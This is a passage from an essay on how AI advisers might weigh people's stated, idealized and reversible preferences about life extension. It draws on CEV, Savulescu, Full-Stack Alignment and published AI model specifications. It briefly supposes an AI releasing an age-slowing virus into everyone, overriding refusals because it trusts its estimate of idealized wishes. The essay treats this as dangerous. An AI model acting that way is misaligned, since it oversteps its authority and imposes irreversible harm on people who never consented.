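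His better safeguard is to ask what advice you would give to a programmer whose values appalled you. De Grey, for example, could imagine that Kass was building the AI. He could hardly tell Kass to correct for the public's "pro-aging trance", because Kass might feel equally entitled to correct for the public's fear of death. They might both accept a rule to correct clear factual errors, whichever side the errors favor. That rule would correct mistaken fears of frailty, but it would not settle the argument about a full life.

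### Public values, reasons and roles

Savulescu's collective reflective equilibrium fits public values and ethical theories together without imagining a perfect Ruth. It adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted deliberators to know the relevant facts, reason logically and imagine the position of everyone affected. Savulescu would gather the public's judgements about particular cases through interviews, citizens' juries, surveys or large online experiments. One such experiment, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million preferences about how driverless cars should behave.

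Savulescu's discussion of age shows how his method works. A hospital has one ventilator and two patients, aged 20 and 60. Utilitarians would save the younger patient, who has about 60 years left, while the older has about 20. Contractualists and the public would also save the younger patient. If the patients were 35 and 50 and each would live another 20 years, the utilitarian reason would no longer apply. The public still favours the younger one, and one reason he suggests is that she has had less life and so deserves more. He notes that the public in East Asian societies does not share this preference for the young. The method could therefore recommend different policies in different countries, and he leaves open where it leads.

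The method would probably lead the ministry to put preventing early deaths first, in line with the fair innings argument. It would not show that living to 120 is bad, or how much the ministry should spend on extending lives that far once it had met the more urgent needs.

Other researchers want AI systems to learn people's reasons instead of their rankings. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that economists who correct preferences for missing facts still have to decide what counts as "full information", and that the preferences don't settle this. It favours structured models of value that separate what someone cares about from habits, slogans and social pressure. One method uses a language model to interview people about what they pay attention to in a difficult choice. People asked how a chatbot should help a Christian girl considering an abortion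 might disagree about what it should recommend but agree that it should pay attention to whether its words are kind and supportive.

Ruth and her neighbour might give opposite answers for similar reasons. Ruth might decline the treatment to make way for her grandchildren, while her neighbour accepts it to help bring up hers. A ministry that knew this could look for policies that served both families. But the choice of model can favour one side. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an assistant that discovers that a user asking about health means "vitality and joy" and not "longevity optimization". That would be a useful discovery about many people, but an assistant that expected it would misunderstand someone who wanted to live as long as possible. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical.

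Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a third approach, in which an AI follows standards suited to its role. They consider informed preferences only a partial solution, because people can change their values without becoming better informed. If Ruth came to love long life after joining a choir of 90-year-olds, neither her old view nor her new one would be more rational. A good assistant, they argue, would admit that it doesn't know which option is best, help her make an informed choice and respect that choice. An AI advising the ministry would have a different role, and the people affected by its advice should agree on its standards. This approach gives Ruth's assistant clear instructions, but the ministry's AI would have to wait for that agreement.

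### What AI companies tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn to write it, whereas someone who relies on Claude for emotional support may need other sources of support too. This standard covers how much a person depends on the AI, not which values she ought to have.

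Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing, but also to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. Claude should not assume too much about what she "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Claude could tell Ruth that she may be wrong about frailty, but it should not act as if her refusal meant yes.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models should follow a chain of command made up of the company's published rules and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An AI built to carry out CEV would instead act directly on its own estimate of humanity's wishes. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should not steer users with an agenda, but should help them clarify their assumptions and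 give critical feedback when appropriate.

These documents state intentions, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to theirs. The documents are also easier to apply to Ruth's decision than to the ministry's, because a user can overrule an assistant, but millions of people who never spoke to the ministry's AI would live with the results of its advice.

### Three rules and three decisions

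An AI could follow people's stated preferences, follow their idealized preferences, or try to keep their options open. The table shows what the AI would do under each rule.

| Decision | Follow stated answers | Follow idealized answers | Keep options open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising Ruth, who declines | Accept her refusal | Correct her factual errors, then rely on a prediction | Tell her whether she can change her mind later |
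| Advising on research funding | Depends on which survey question the AI uses | More research on frailty, with no clear answer on living to 120 | Fund enough research to give people a choice |
| Changing ageing for everyone | Leave ageing alone | Act only if idealized wishes strongly agree | Offer treatment without imposing it |

For Ruth's own decision, the three rules can lead to nearly the same result. The assistant should correct any mistake about frailty, explain how long the offer will last, and then accept her answer. Yudkowsky recommends a similar approach between friends. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting each other's volitions and too fond of interfering. He thought different precautions would apply to a superintelligent AI, but an assistant that can misread Ruth has good reason to follow the rule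 for friends. Keeping her options open doesn't require making her take the treatment, since she is entitled to give up her own options, as people do when they marry or have children.

The rules give different answers about research funding. People's stated preferences conflict, since many who would refuse a treatment themselves still support the research. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against adding up answers without checking whether people were judging their own welfare or what would be best overall. Pew's personal question is mostly about people's own welfare, while a budget decision is about what would be best overall. Idealizing preferences would help correct the mistake about frailty, but it would not reliably show how much a year of life at 110 is worth.

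Keeping options open favours at least some research, because Ruth's neighbour can take a treatment only if it exists, and Ruth can still refuse it. But the same money could save a child with malaria, who would lose every option by dying. The ministry therefore can't use this rule to set the budget without a view about whose options matter most. It could begin with research on frailty and dementia, which people who disagree about living to 120 can support and which might also show whether slowing ageing is possible.

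The third decision is the most dangerous. Suppose an AI could release a harmless virus that slowed ageing in everyone, including the many people who would refuse a treatment. An AI that followed idealized preferences might release it if it were confident that everyone would be grateful. Any error in its method would then affect everyone at once. Current evidence does not justify that confidence, because nobody knows what most of CEV's clauses would produce.

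The compromise of letting each person choose is much better than the virus, but Yudkowsky rejected individual choice as the starting rule for a superintelligent AI. He did so because he thought humanity could move from a collective decision to individual choice but not back again, so any mistake in the rules for how individuals affect each other would become permanent. Voluntary life extension would raise a milder form of this problem. Ruth could refuse the treatment, but she would still live among people who had taken it, and they would affect jobs, pensions and elections.

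### What can be undone

Uncertainty is usually a reason to prefer the choice that a person can reverse. If the treatment needed repeating, Ruth could accept it now and stop later. If it worked only before a certain age, she could not refuse now and accept at 85. Suppose she gives a probability *p* to wanting the extra years when the time comes. Having them would then be worth 10 to her, while taking a treatment she turned out not to want would cost her 1. Accepting is the better bet if

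$$10p > 1(1-p), \quad\text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{11}$$

So even a 10 per cent chance would be enough. The figures are invented, and a treatment with severe side effects would need a much higher chance. Someone who refuses on principle could also object that the loss from accepting is far more than 1 if it means betraying what she believes. But Ruth's assistant would be right to point out that death is final and that she could stop the treatment, provided it offered this as a reason for her to weigh rather than a verdict.

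For a whole society, waiting seems to be the reversible choice. A government that delays a treatment can release it later. If it releases the treatment and regrets it, it can reverse the decision only by withdrawing the treatment from people who would then age and die, which few governments would or should do. It could still remedy some of the harms by raising the retirement age, taxing large fortunes or no longer offering the treatment to new patients, but it would be much harder to remove a ruler who had used the extra decades to secure his power.

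But a decision to wait can be reversed only for those who survive the wait. In a country where a million people die each year, ten million would die during a ten-year delay. If 38 per cent of them had wanted the treatment, 3.8 million would have died without the choice, although the treatment would have come too late to help many of them. Whether that is worse than a small risk of a permanent dictatorship depends on how large the risk is and whether the delay would reduce it, so a general appeal to caution can't settle the question.

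The government could use a ten-year wait to set term limits, reform pensions and follow volunteers who had taken the treatment, since the wait would achieve little if it merely hoped that opinion would change. Older volunteers would be the best to start with, if the treatment still worked at their age. They have the least time left, and because more of them would normally die within ten years, researchers would find out sooner whether the treatment had helped.
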